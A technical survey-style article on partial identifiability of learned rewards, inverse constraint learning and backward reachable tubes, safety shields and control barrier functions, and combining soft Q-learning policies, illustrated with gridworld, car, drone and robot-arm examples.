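Demonstrators who always act optimally cannot reveal a reward's scale or any shaping term added to it, and their behaviour also fits a reward of zero everywhere.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out exactly which rewards are compatible with the demonstrations, and these can differ in more than scale and shaping. A compatible reward can make each inferior move worse by any amount, and the amount can differ from one tile to the next. If the demonstrators never step into lava, their behaviour shows that lava is not worth entering from the tiles they passed, but it does not show how bad lava is.

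Demonstrators who sometimes make mistakes reveal more about their reward than those who never do. If someone often takes a slightly worse route and rarely takes a terrible one, those frequencies indicate how much worse each route is. A common model assumes that experts maximise their reward plus λ times the entropy of their choices, so they take every action with some probability, and better actions more often. With an all-zero reward, such an expert would choose every action equally often, so any visible preference rules that reward out.

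For this kind of expert, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, found every reward that fits a given policy π:

f(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a) v(s′)

Here v can assign any number to each state. On a floor with six tiles and four moves, a reward has 24 entries. The four probabilities on each tile must add up to 1, so even perfect knowledge of the policy gives only 18 independent numbers, and the other six are the values of v.

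The terms containing v are a shaping term with potential −v, averaged over the states the action might lead to. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces the same result to economists' models of choice and calls it "a fact about the model" rather than a property of any estimator. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it to continuous states and actions, where rewards are also undetermined in parts of the environment that the expert has no chance of visiting.

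The learner can determine the reward's scale only if it knows λ. Doubling both the reward and λ leaves every probability in the formula unchanged, so a careless expert with strong preferences can look exactly like a careful one with weak preferences. Villin and colleagues assume that the learner knows λ. If the assumed value is wrong, their guarantees still hold, but with an extra error that grows the further the expert is from optimal under the assumed model.

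Much of this ambiguity is harmless while the environment stays the same. Skalse and colleagues show that for most sources of data, any reward compatible with the data is enough to compute an optimal policy in the environment where it was learned. The ambiguity becomes a problem when engineers combine that reward with another one or use it in a different environment.

### Adding rewards, and taking the smaller or larger

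Suppose two learners recover rewards R₁ and R₂, each with an unknown shaping term attached. Their sum is

R₁ + γΦ₁(s′) − Φ₁(s) + R₂ + γΦ₂(s′) − Φ₂(s) = R₁ + R₂ + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ = Φ₁ + Φ₂. The two unknown terms merge into a single shaping term, so the best policy for the learned sum is also the best policy for R₁ + R₂. The same holds for any weighted sum. Both rewards must share a discount factor, and if the learners store one number for each state and action, as in Cao and colleagues' formula, they must also share the same dynamics.

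This guarantee covers combining learned rewards, but only when their scales are known. Suppose one group demonstrates recharging and another demonstrates avoiding lava. If the second group never makes a mistake, lava penalties of 2 and 6 explain its behaviour equally well. Each penalty can be added to the charger reward from the invented example, with the eight-step detour as the only way around the lava. With a penalty of 2, the robot goes through the lava. A penalty of 6 lowers that route's score to −0.85, so the robot takes the detour. Even perfect demonstrations of both tasks therefore leave the size of the penalty arbitrary, and that size determines which route the robot takes.

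Taking the smaller or larger of two rewards does not give this protection, even when both scales are known. For example, a robot moves to either tile A or tile B, and then the run ends. Reward 1 gives 2 points for A and 5 for B, while reward 2 gives 4 for A and 3 for B. An equal amount added to both reward 1 values is a shaping term, because it corresponds to changing only the starting tile's potential.

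| Combination | Reward 1 unchanged | Reward 1 raised by 3 | Reward 1 lowered by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | A 6, B 8: choose B | A 9, B 11: choose B | A 3, B 5: choose B |
| Minimum | A 2, B 3: choose B | A 4, B 3: choose A | A −1, B 2: choose B |
| Maximum | A 4, B 5: choose B | A 5, B 8: choose B | A 4, B 3: choose A |

Reward 1 alone favours B in all three columns, so no demonstration of its task could distinguish the columns. The sum also always favours B, but the minimum and the maximum can each favour A instead. Specifications also combine by minimum and maximum, but they avoid this problem because their scores are fixed at 1 and 0 and so cannot shift by an unknown amount.

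### When ambiguity spoils transfer

Shaping terms leave the best policy unchanged under any dynamics. They can still spoil a learned reward's transfer, because the learner often stores the result of shaping under the old dynamics.

A robot is at a fork. Turning left leads to a charger, which gives a reward of 1 on the next step, and turning right leads to an empty tile. With γ = 0.9, turning left is worth 0.9. A second reward function gives 0.9 for the act of turning left and nothing at the charger. It equals the first plus a shaping term, with a potential of 1 on the charger's tile and 0 elsewhere, so the robot behaves the same way under both. If someone then swaps the robot's motor cables, turning left leads to the empty tile and turning right leads to the charger. Under the first reward function, the robot now turns right and recharges, but under the second it still gets its reward for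 turning left, so it never recharges.

Skalse and colleagues proved a broader result for rewards that may depend on the state an action leads to. If the outcome probabilities of an action in some state differ between the old and new environments, then for any average reward you choose, some reward function fits all the old data perfectly and gives that action that average in the new environment. If enough actions change, the learned reward is essentially unconstrained in the new environment. Rewards that depend only on the state and action don't have this freedom, but they can still fail, as in the fork example.

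A learned reward can also fail when the discount factor changes. Suppose a reward learned under a discount factor γ₁ includes a shaping term with potential Φ, and a robot then uses that reward with a different factor γ₂. The shaping terms no longer cancel across steps, so each time the robot enters a state s, an amount proportional to (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s) remains in its total reward. If γ₁ is 0.9, γ₂ is 0.69 and the lava tile has a potential of 20, entering the lava brings a hidden bonus of 4.2 before discounting. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* rules out any guarantee for a changed discount factor because of hidden shaping terms like this one.

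One remedy is to let the reward depend only on the tile. This rules out rewarding the robot for turning left, but Cao and colleagues show that it isn't always enough. On a floor coloured like a chessboard, where every move takes the robot to a neighbouring tile, the robot alternates between black and white. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the learned reward is 1 higher than the true reward on every black tile and 1.11 lower on every white one. After discounting, the 1 gained on each black tile cancels the 1.11 lost on the next white tile. Every endless path from a given starting tile therefore gains or loses the same total, and the robot's behaviour does not change. If engineers later let the robot stand still, it can stay on a black tile and collect the extra 1 on every step.

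Cao and colleagues give the exact condition for avoiding this ambiguity when moves always succeed. Two tiles are linked if the robot can reach either one in a single move from the same tile. If chains of links connect all the tiles, the expert's policy determines, up to a constant, a reward that depends only on the tile. On the chessboard, links connect only tiles of the same colour. If the demonstrators could also have stood still, each tile would have been linked to its neighbours, removing the ambiguity.

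### More environments and more experts

Watching the expert in a second environment can show whether the expert turned left at the fork to reach the charger or for the turn itself. After someone swaps the cables, an expert seeking the charger will turn right, while one rewarded for turning left will still turn left. Cao and colleagues proved that two environments that differ in the right way are enough to determine the whole reward up to a constant, assuming the experts follow the entropy model with a known λ. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a simple test for when this fails. The reward cannot be identified if one shaping term in the first environment and another in the second can make two different rewards look the same.

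The theorem assumes exact knowledge of the experts' policies. Cao and colleagues warn that when the environments differ only slightly, small errors in estimating those policies can become large errors in the reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, who built the example in which a learner recovers the reverse of the true reward, also show that under suitable conditions a single expert is enough if the dynamics change only slightly.

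Two experts with the same dynamics can also help if one is less patient than the other. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies experts who share a reward but differ in their dynamics or discount factors. At the fork with λ = 1, an expert with a discount factor of 0.9 turns left 71% of the time, whether the reward comes at the turn or later at the charger. An expert with a discount factor of 0.5 also turns left 71% of the time if the reward comes at the turn, but only 62% of the time if it comes at the charger. This works only because the experts are imperfect. If they always took the best action, both would turn left every time under either reward.

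More data from one environment cannot replace this variety. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) proved in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave the reward ambiguous if another environment allows comparisons that the first does not. In their example, two small grids have the same kinds of tile and the same true reward. Every reward that fits optimal behaviour in the first grid also fits it in the second, but some rewards that fit the second do not fit the first. A teacher who uses only the second grid can therefore leave the robot with a reward that fails in the first.

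In the invented lava example, a demonstration of the eight-step detour raises the smallest compatible penalty from 1.48 to 4.02. A person could supply the same information by ranking the detour above the path through the lava. Larian and colleagues show that unlimited comparisons narrow down the reward more than unlimited demonstrations, because people can rank any two paths, including bad ones that no expert would demonstrate. With only a few examples, demonstrations narrow it down more, because each one implies that the chosen path is better than many others.

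Larian and colleagues also tested how to choose the environments. They generated 50 lava grids that had different layouts but the same true reward, including −8 for standing on lava and −2 for standing next to it. Their algorithm picked layouts that revealed different facts about the reward, then picked examples within them. On ten held-out layouts, the learned rewards led to almost no loss, while the same number of randomly chosen examples led to a clear loss. When the examples were demonstrations, the algorithm needed 5.5 layouts on average. But it had a large advantage because the simulated teacher knew the true reward and could see which examples would be informative.

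In one of Villin and colleagues' experiments, the learner had to choose for itself which of 100 random mazes to request demonstrations in. Each maze had three possible goals. After 20 demonstrations, it did as well as a learner that cycled through the mazes did after 100. It often chose mazes where no goal could be reached. An expert in such a maze wanders at random, which reveals that the ordinary tiles are all worth the same.

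Another result from Villin and colleagues bears on Ng and Russell's claim that rewards transfer better than policies. They trained several methods on randomly generated environments with 20 states and tested them on 1,000 unseen ones. When the training environments differed from each other to varying degrees, a reward learned in one of them had a worst-case loss of 0.244. Behaviour cloning from one environment had a lower loss of 0.200, and rewards learned from actively chosen environments had a lower loss still, 0.126. Inferring a reward therefore helped with several environments but increased the loss with only one.

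Some error remains however many demonstrations are collected, because some aspects of the reward matter in the new environment but do not affect behaviour in any of the available ones. Only adding a suitable environment to the set reduces this error.

### Choosing a policy for the worst compatible reward

Sometimes no further environments are available. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object that most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward from the compatible set and then act as if it were the true one. They propose keeping the whole set, R, and choosing the option x that solves

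min over x of [max over r in R of L(r, x)]

where L(r, x) is the loss from choosing x if r is the true reward. For a robot planning a route, the loss is the gap between the best achievable total and the total on its chosen route. The method also reports the size of the worst-case loss, so engineers can tell when the demonstrations are too uninformative to rely on.

This bounds the robot's performance but doesn't guarantee that it stays out of lava. In the invented grid with the eight-step detour, if the true lava penalty could be anything from 1.48 to 8, driving through the lava loses at most 2.75 compared with the better route, and taking the detour loses at most 1.75. A robot that must commit to one route takes the detour to minimize its worst loss. But if the designer assumes the penalty is at most 5, the lava route's worst loss falls to 0.68, and the robust choice is to drive through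 the lava.

If the robot can choose between routes at random and penalties can be as high as 8, the best policy by the robust criterion enters the lava in about 39% of runs. Its worst-case average loss is 1.07, which is lower than that of either fixed route, but it breaks the safety rule each time it enters the lava. Engineers who want the rule to hold on every run have to impose it separately.

Lazzati and Metelli's practical algorithm handles a narrower problem, estimating how strongly someone prefers one policy to another. Whether the robust choice can be computed efficiently for other uses, such as planning, depends on the use and the kind of feedback. When even the robust choice has an unacceptable worst-case loss, Lazzati and Metelli advise collecting more feedback or, if none is available, accepting a weaker guarantee.

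## A learned safety constraint that depends on the vehicle's brakes

A robot that is penalized for crossing lava may still cross it when the detour is long. A constraint removes that trade-off by forbidding certain states, and people can teach constraints by example, just as they can rewards. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, describe a kitchen robot that should not break plates, whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. Nobody tells a human helper that rule, and an engineer could easily forget to write it down. The hope is to infer the rule once from safe demonstrations and apply it to every new task.

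### Inferring what the demonstrator avoided

Inverse constraint learning starts from a known reward and looks for reward that the demonstrator passed up. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two bridges. The lower bridge is the quicker way to the goal, but a lion is on it, so the demonstrator takes the upper one. A learner that knows only the reward for arriving quickly can conclude from this choice that something rules out the lower bridge.

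Kim and colleagues' algorithm alternates between training a policy to earn as much reward as possible under the current constraint and picking the constraint that best separates this policy's behaviour from the demonstrator's. The initial constraint forbids nothing. Kim and colleagues prove that one of the constraints the algorithm finds yields a policy that earns at least as much reward as the demonstrator. That policy also violates the true constraint no more than the demonstrator does, apart from an error that shrinks with more rounds. The guarantee is weaker for new tasks, because it covers the average over tasks of the same general kind and assumes that the dynamics stay the same.

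Demonstrations of a single task are often not enough to learn a constraint, because the learner may forbid every state the demonstrator had no reason to visit. In one experiment, a simulated four-legged robot had to learn the walls of a maze from demonstrations of ten tasks. A constraint learned from one task contained false walls that blocked more than half of the other tasks. Learning ten constraints separately and taking their average or maximum also failed. Training one constraint on all ten tasks together approximately recovered the walls.

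The learner could instead store what it infers as a penalty to add to each task's reward. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, prove that one penalty may not work for two tasks, even if the learner knows both rewards. Suppose a rule lets a robot take a risky shortcut on at most one run in ten. The shortcut gains 1 point on the first task and 3 on the second, so on both tasks the best permitted policy takes it on exactly one run in ten. A penalty of 1 makes that policy optimal on the first task, because both routes then score the same, but the second task needs a penalty of 3. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives another example, in which a penalty and a constraint learned in the same environment lead to different routes once the reward changes.

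### States from which failure is inevitable

A car travelling at 10 metres per second towards a tree 5 metres away will crash if it needs 10 metres to stop and cannot steer around the tree. Control engineers distinguish the failure set, here the states in which the car has already hit the tree, from the backward reachable tube, the larger set of states from which hitting it is inevitable. The failure set depends only on where the tree is, but the tube also depends on the car's brakes and steering.

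*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) shows that inverse constraint learning finds the inevitable-failure set. Most work on the method had assumed that it finds the failure set.

The first result is a lemma about two drivers with the same car and the same goals. One must stay out of the failure set, and the other must stay out of the inevitable-failure set, which contains it. Any driver who enters the inevitable-failure set will end up in the failure set, so the first driver has to avoid both, as the second already does. The two drivers therefore have the same policies to choose from, and the same ones are best. As with ambiguous rewards, no number of perfect demonstrations from that car is enough to distinguish the two constraints.

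The lemma leaves open which of the two the algorithm will pick. Qadri and colleagues answer this with a theorem about a single round of learning. At the start nothing is forbidden, and the learner maximises its reward plus the entropy of its choices, so it visits every state with some probability. The algorithm then trains a classifier to tell the learner's states from the demonstrator's. The best possible classifier gives each state s the score

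c(s) = log(ρ_learner(s) / ρ_demonstrator(s))

where ρ is how often each of them visits the state. If the learner spends 2% of its time in a state and the demonstrator 1%, the score is log 2, or about 0.69. If the demonstrator never goes there, the score is infinite and the state is forbidden. A safe demonstrator never enters the inevitable-failure set. If the demonstrator also visits every state outside it, the forbidden states are exactly the inevitable-failure set.

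The theorem assumes perfect optimisation, exact knowledge of the visiting frequencies and a demonstrator whose choices are random enough to cover every safe state. The last assumption is the least realistic. The score is infinite for any unvisited state, so safe states missing from the demonstrations are forbidden too. Kim and colleagues warned about this excess caution. Demonstrations of several tasks help because each safe state only has to be visited in at least one task.

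Qadri and colleagues tested the result on two simulated cars that had to drive around a circular obstacle of radius 1. Both cars had a default forward speed of 0.6. The agile one could change its speed by up to 1.5 and turn at a rate of up to 1.5. The less agile one had limits of 0.7 for both. A disturbance could push either car at up to 0.6 along each axis, or about 0.85 diagonally. When facing the obstacle, the agile car can reverse at 0.9, which is fast enough to escape even the strongest push. The less agile car can reverse at only 0.1, so a push of 0.6 drives it into the obstacle.

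The researchers computed each car's inevitable-failure set directly, on a grid of eight million states, and then ran Kim and colleagues' algorithm on about 200 demonstrations per car. The learned constraints resembled the computed sets. Qadri and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to parts of the state space that few demonstrations covered. The less agile car's constraint was visibly larger, although both cars faced the same obstacle. The agile car's constraint was close to the obstacle itself. Earlier studies often used agile systems, which may explain why their authors believed they had recovered the failure set.

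### Moving the constraint to another car

A car travelling at speed v that brakes at a constant rate a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. At 10 metres per second, a car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 10 metres, and one that brakes at 2.5 needs 20. Suppose each car drives straight at a wall, and a learner infers a perfect constraint from each car's demonstrations. At 10 metres per second, the first car's constraint forbids being within 10 metres of the wall, and the second's forbids being within 20.

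Suppose the second car checks the first car's constraint at each moment. At 10 metres per second and 15 metres from the wall, it is well within the constraint but already certain to crash. If it brakes only when it reaches the 10-metre limit, it hits the wall at about 7 metres per second.

The constraint is safe for the second car if the car plans with its own brakes and looks far enough ahead. Such a planner would never have let the car get to 15 metres from the wall at that speed, because every plan from there eventually breaks the rule. After one second of full braking from 15 metres, the car is 6.25 metres from the wall and travelling at 7.5 metres per second. The first car could still stop from there in 5.6 metres, so the rule is satisfied, and a planner that looks only one second ahead finds no violation.

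In the braking example, a less agile car that plans with a moderately agile car's constraint is not overcautious, although Qadri and colleagues expect it to be. It has to start braking 20 metres from the wall, which is exactly its own stopping distance. A borrowed constraint also causes no overcaution whenever it comes from a vehicle whose inevitable-failure set lies inside that of the vehicle using it. A vehicle that stays out of the larger set also stays out of the smaller one, so the constraint rules out no safe option.

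Transferring the constraint in the other direction does cause overcaution. Under the second car's constraint, the first car may not travel at 10 metres per second within 20 metres of the wall, although it needs only 10 metres to stop. By 10 metres from the wall, it must unnecessarily have slowed to 7 metres per second. If it starts 15 metres away at full speed, no plan satisfies the constraint. Anwar and colleagues reported that learned constraints transfer to agents with different bodies. The braking example suggests that such transfer can fail when the new body is much more agile than the old one, or when the agent checks the constraint without planning ahead.

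### Intersecting constraints from several vehicles

Qadri and colleagues suggest a repair for future work. Engineers would collect demonstrations under several dynamics, learn a constraint from each set, and forbid only the states that all the constraints forbid. The failure set would stay forbidden because every constraint includes it, but states from which only some vehicles are bound to fail would be allowed.

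For the two cars, this intersection is the first car's constraint, which forbids being within 10 metres of the wall at full speed. Adding a third car that brakes at 10 metres per second squared would reduce the distance to 5 metres, but adding a hundred cars with worse brakes than the first car's would not change it. A variety of vehicles helps more when they escape in different ways. If one car brakes well and another steers well, the intersection contains only states from which neither can escape, and it may be much smaller than either constraint. A new vehicle may have neither ability, so it must still plan ahead with its own dynamics.

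In practice, learned constraints also contain mistakes. Suppose each of five constraints wrongly forbids 20% of the safe states and wrongly permits 5% of the failure states, and that the mistakes are independent. Their intersection forbids a state only if all five constraints forbid it, so it forbids just 0.03% of the safe states but permits 23% of the failure states. Taking the intersection therefore makes the result less cautious but also less safe, unless the individual constraints almost never miss a real failure.

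Learned rewards have a stronger guarantee here, because Villin and colleagues' bound on transfer error shrinks at the same rate regardless of how many dynamics are available. No comparable theorem yet exists for the intersection of constraints.

Qadri and colleagues also propose describing states by features that do not depend on the dynamics. If the features include the car's position but not its speed, demonstrations in which the car drives slowly up to the wall will cover every position short of contact, and the learned constraint will be the wall itself. This works only if somebody demonstrates such slow approaches and the designer already knows which features to leave out.

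### Guarantees about part of the constraint

An older method avoids the confusion by not trying to recover the whole constraint. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, assume that the learner knows the vehicle's dynamics and the quantity the demonstrator was trying to minimise, such as path length. If the demonstration is the safe path that minimises this quantity, every path with a lower value that the vehicle could have taken must break the constraint somewhere. The algorithm generates such paths, divides the space into cells, and searches for sets of forbidden cells such that every generated path passes through at least one and no demonstrated path passes through any.

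Many sets usually fit. The algorithm takes each undecided cell in turn, supposes that it is safe, and checks whether any set still fits. If none does, every set that fits must contain the cell. The true failure set is always one of these sets, so the cell is guaranteed to be unsafe. The test does not mark a state outside the failure set as unsafe, even if failure is inevitable from that state.

A grid of 25 cells with a U-shaped obstacle has 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible sets of forbidden cells. Four demonstrations alone reduce these to 256, and adding the paths that score better than the demonstrations reduces them to three. Further demonstrations cannot settle the last two uncertain cells, because no task has a better-scoring path that passes through only one of them.

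The guarantee covers only cells within one step of the vehicle's movement from an obstacle's edge. A path that goes deeper also crosses outer cells, so the method can't tell which cell makes the path unsafe. In Chou and colleagues' experiments, the guaranteed region was often much smaller than the obstacle, so a robot that avoided only that region could still crash. The guarantee also requires an obstacle that lines up with the grid and paths recorded finely enough to register every cell they cross. When paths were recorded too coarsely, the method sometimes marked safe cells near an obstacle as unsafe.

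Lindner and colleagues instead prove which policies are certain to be safe. Their constraints limit average totals, such as the expected time spent too close to another car. If two demonstrated policies both stay within such a limit, so does a robot that chooses between them by flipping a coin, and so does any policy whose feature totals are a weighted average of the demonstrators' totals. Without more assumptions, no larger set of policies is certain to be safe. Kim and colleagues object that a robot confined to mixtures of old behaviour may do very badly on a new task. Since the limits apply to averages, a safe mixture can also still include an unsafe run.

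### Shields

Once engineers know the failure set, they can keep the robot out of it separately from the reward. A shield lists the allowed actions for each state. It leaves the policy's action unchanged if that action is allowed and otherwise replaces it with one that is. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the replacement is the allowed action with the highest Q-value.

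Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, note that rewards play no part in computing which states are safe. Raising the reward for reaching a charger therefore cannot lead the robot through lava, although it could when lava only carried a penalty. To compute the shield, the algorithm removes the failure states, then the states from which failure is inevitable, and allows only actions that are certain to avoid both. The removed states are the same set that inverse constraint learning recovers, but here they are computed from the failure set and the robot's own dynamics. If a mechanic fits weaker brakes, the engineers can keep the failure set and recompute the shield.

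To rule out failure completely, the designer must know every state each action might lead to, but not how likely each outcome is. Among the shields that rule out failure, *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) singles out the "most permissive" one, which allows the largest set of actions in every state.

If moves can go wrong anywhere, ruling out all risk may leave the robot unable to act, so many shields allow a small risk. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested risk thresholds of 1% and 0.1% in a gridworld where the robot can slip into lava. With either shield, the robot earned high rewards early in training and rarely entered the lava. Without one, it still learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training.

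A robot can also learn the dynamics that its shield depends on, but the guarantee is then weaker. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes the shield from a range of dynamics that fit the data. This shield is safe with high confidence and restricts the robot less as the estimates improve. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) compares three levels of knowledge. If the robot knows the transition probabilities, the shield limits the risk from the first training step. If it estimates them, the guarantee is statistical. If it learns only how risky each action is, without modelling the dynamics, the proof shows that it eventually converges to the right answer.

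Goodall and Belardinelli's shield also handles rules that depend on history, such as "do not recharge while wet", by adding the necessary memory to the robot's state. The robot trains a backup policy only to avoid breaking the rule, and this policy takes over when the next action would be too risky. If the total risk limit is 1% over 100 moves, each move can carry a risk of at most 0.01%.

### When two shields leave no move

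A robot can combine shields for separate constraints by taking only the actions that all of them allow, but it may then reach a place where no action is allowed. Suppose a robot must avoid both lava and water. A ramp leads down to a landing where the robot can neither stop nor turn back. From the landing, going left leads into lava and going right leads into water. The floor beyond each of them is clear.

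| Action on the landing | Lava shield | Water shield | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, into lava | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Right, into water | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Each shield allows one action, but no action satisfies both. The mistake was entering the ramp, which both shields allowed because each constraint could still be met on its own. A single shield for both lava and water would have blocked entry to the ramp, because violating one constraint or the other is inevitable from the landing. The inevitable-failure set for two constraints together can therefore be larger than the union of their separate sets.

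*Decoupled Planning for Multiple Omega-Regular Objectives* (Avni, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) states a condition that rules this out. If each objective can still be satisfied by some continuation of the path so far, then a single continuation must satisfy them all. Under this condition, separately built shields always have an allowed action in common, and taking only such actions preserves every safety constraint. Avni and colleagues call the condition mild, but it fails on the ramp. Checking it requires examining the constraints together, which is part of the work that separate shields were meant to avoid.

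Carr and colleagues divide the map, rather than the rules, among smaller shields. Each shield enforces the same requirements in its own region and accounts for the states just across the border. This avoids the clash on the landing, because the shield for that region covers both lava and water. In their experiments, dividing the map also made shields practical in environments about a hundred times larger than earlier methods could handle.

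The same problem arises for vehicles with limited acceleration. Yang and He (2026), in *Joint-Feasibility Margin Feedback for Bounded-Input Second-Order Control Barrier Functions*, simulate a drone that must stay within 500 metres of two radio stations. It starts 450 metres from each, flying away from both at about 20 metres per second, and can accelerate by at most 2 metres per second squared along each axis. Its retreat from one station slows fastest if it accelerates diagonally back towards that station's side, which gives about 2.4 metres per second squared towards the station. For the other station, the best direction is the backward diagonal on the other side. The best compromise is to accelerate straight back, which gives only about 1.95 metres per second squared towards each.

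Yang and He measure the margin by which all the constraints can be met at once. For each possible acceleration, they find the margin of the constraint closest to being broken, and then they choose the acceleration that makes this margin largest. If the resulting shared margin is negative, no acceleration satisfies every constraint. A standard controller checked only the present moment, and half a second later the drone was in a state where the shared margin was −0.19, although either station's constraint alone could still have been met with a margin of at least 0.15. A controller that predicted the shared margin one step ahead changed its command and kept it at 1.46.

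They then tested both controllers on four drones that had to reach a ship while staying in contact and avoiding collisions. In all 20 runs, the standard controller had no permitted acceleration left after about 32 seconds. The second controller intervened one or two seconds before that point and completed all 20. When the ship was 10% closer, both controllers always succeeded and the second never intervened. Looking half a second ahead was enough in these runs, but Yang and He do not prove that it always will be. On a long ramp, a robot that looked one step ahead would detect the problem only after it could no longer turn back.

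Controllers like these use a control barrier function, a formula that limits how quickly a vehicle may approach the edge of its safe set. *On the Degree of Safety* (2026) proves that when no action satisfies the formula, adjusting it can help only if the vehicle is physically able to stay in the safe set from every state in it. The robot on the ramp can't do this if its safe set contains the landing, so no formula for that set will work. The engineers have to exclude the ramp from the safe set or give the robot brakes that can hold it on the landing.

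## A robot arm that stacks blocks while avoiding an obstacle

A shield keeps a safety rule separate from the reward, but engineers can also train a robot to avoid an obstacle as a separate skill and then blend it with the main task. Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues (2018) did this in *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* with a seven-jointed arm that stacks Lego blocks. They trained one policy to stack and another to avoid an obstacle, and combined them by averaging their Q-functions. Both policies were learned by trial and error on hand-written rewards, but researchers now combine policies learned from demonstrations in much the same way.

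### Soft Q-learning

Soft Q-learning trains a robot to choose as the imperfect experts in the entropy model do, maximising its reward plus λ times the entropy of its choices. Three equations define it:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ T(s′|s,a) V(s′)

V(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/λ)

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ)

The first equation is the usual one for Q-values, with V(s′) in place of the highest Q-value in the next state. V is a "soft maximum", a little higher than the largest Q-value because it includes the value of the entropy. The algorithm applies the first two equations repeatedly until the values settle, and the third then gives the probability of each action. If two actions have Q-values of 1 and 0, the robot takes the better one 73% of the time when λ is 1, and more than 99.99% of the time when λ is 0.1.

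The arm's actions are continuous torques at its joints, so the sum over actions becomes an integral that is too hard to compute exactly. Haarnoja and colleagues therefore trained one neural network to estimate the Q-values and another to draw actions with roughly the probabilities those Q-values imply.

Suppose a robot learns to push a cylinder to a line across a table, and any point on the line will do. A deterministic policy may always stop at the same point. A soft policy's randomness spreads its attempts along the line, so it is easier to combine with a second skill that requires a particular point.

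### Averaging Q-functions multiplies policies

To combine two skills with rewards r₁ and r₂, Haarnoja and colleagues aim for the averaged reward ½(r₁ + r₂) and approximate its Q-function by

Q_avg(s,a) = ½(Q₁(s,a) + Q₂(s,a))

Putting this average into the formula for the policy gives

π_avg(a|s) ∝ √(π₁(a|s) π₂(a|s))

Adding Q-functions therefore means multiplying action probabilities, so an action is likely only if both policies give it a reasonable chance. Suppose an arm can go left of an obstacle, straight on or right of it. The stacking policy gives these moves probabilities of 45%, 50% and 5%, and the avoidance policy gives them 60%, 1% and 39%. The combined policy gives them 71%, 10% and 19%. It usually takes the move that suits both skills, but it heads for the obstacle ten times as often as the avoidance policy does.

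Many older controllers add the commands from their components. If one component commands forward motion and another commands backward motion, the sum can be zero and the robot stalls in front of the obstacle. *Composable Energy Policies for Reactive Motion Generation and Reinforcement Learning* (Urain, Li and colleagues, 2021) multiplies the components' action distributions to avoid such conflicts. The component that steers towards the target allows a range of directions, and the product gives higher probability to those that also lead past the obstacle.

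### How far the average can be wrong

Because each Q-function assumes that the robot will pursue only its own skill, the average can promise more than any single policy can deliver. Haarnoja and colleagues bound the excess in a lemma, stated for λ = 1. If Q* is the true Q-function for the averaged reward, then

Q_avg(s,a) ≥ Q*(s,a) ≥ Q_avg(s,a) − C(s,a)

The correction C depends on how much the two policies disagree in later states:

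C(s,a) = γ Σ T(s′|s,a) [½D(s′) + max C(s′,a′)]

D(s′) = −2 log Σ √(π₁(a′|s′) π₂(a′|s′))

D is the Rényi divergence of order one half. The sum inside the logarithm is the policies' overlap, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they never choose the same action. The published lemma uses D rather than ½D, but its proof gives the tighter version shown here.

The formula is easiest to check when only one decision remains after the current one. In that last state s′ there is no future to misjudge, so averaging the two Q-functions there is exact. The policy equation rearranges to exp(Qᵢ) = πᵢ exp(Vᵢ), and the true value of the last state is therefore

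V*(s′) = log Σ exp(½Q₁ + ½Q₂) = ½V₁ + ½V₂ + log Σ √(π₁π₂)

The averaged Q-function for the current action uses ½V₁ + ½V₂ and leaves out the last term, log(overlap). That term is negative unless the policies agree, so the average is too high by −γ log(overlap), which equals ½γD.

Suppose two policies choose between the same two final actions, one with probabilities (0.99, 0.01) and the other with (0.01, 0.99). Their overlap is 2√0.0099, or about 0.199. The divergence is about 3.23, and the average is too high by 1.61γ. The table shows how these figures change as each policy puts more probability on its preferred action.

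| Probability each policy gives its own favourite | Overlap | Divergence | Overestimate, before discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.980 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 0.600 | 1.02 | 0.51 |
| 0.99 | 0.199 | 3.23 | 1.61 |
| 0.999 | 0.063 | 5.52 | 2.76 |

The divergence grows without limit as the two policies become deterministic. Haarnoja and colleagues conclude that deterministic policies are poorly suited to combination.

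That conclusion is stronger than the formula supports, because for other values of λ the overestimate is λ times ½γD. The probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 arise when λ is 1 and each skill assigns a value of 4.6 to its preferred action and 0 to the other. Lowering λ to 0.1 makes both policies almost deterministic and raises the divergence to about 45, but the overestimate rises only from 1.61γ to 2.23γ. It cannot exceed 2.3γ, because the estimate uses 4.6 for each skill, while either action earns an average of 2.3.

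A theorem then bounds what the combined policy actually loses, compared with the best policy for the averaged reward. Starting from state s and action a, the loss is at most L(s,a), where

L(s,a) = γ Σ T(s′|s,a) Σ π_avg(a′|s′) [C(s′,a′) + L(s′,a′)]

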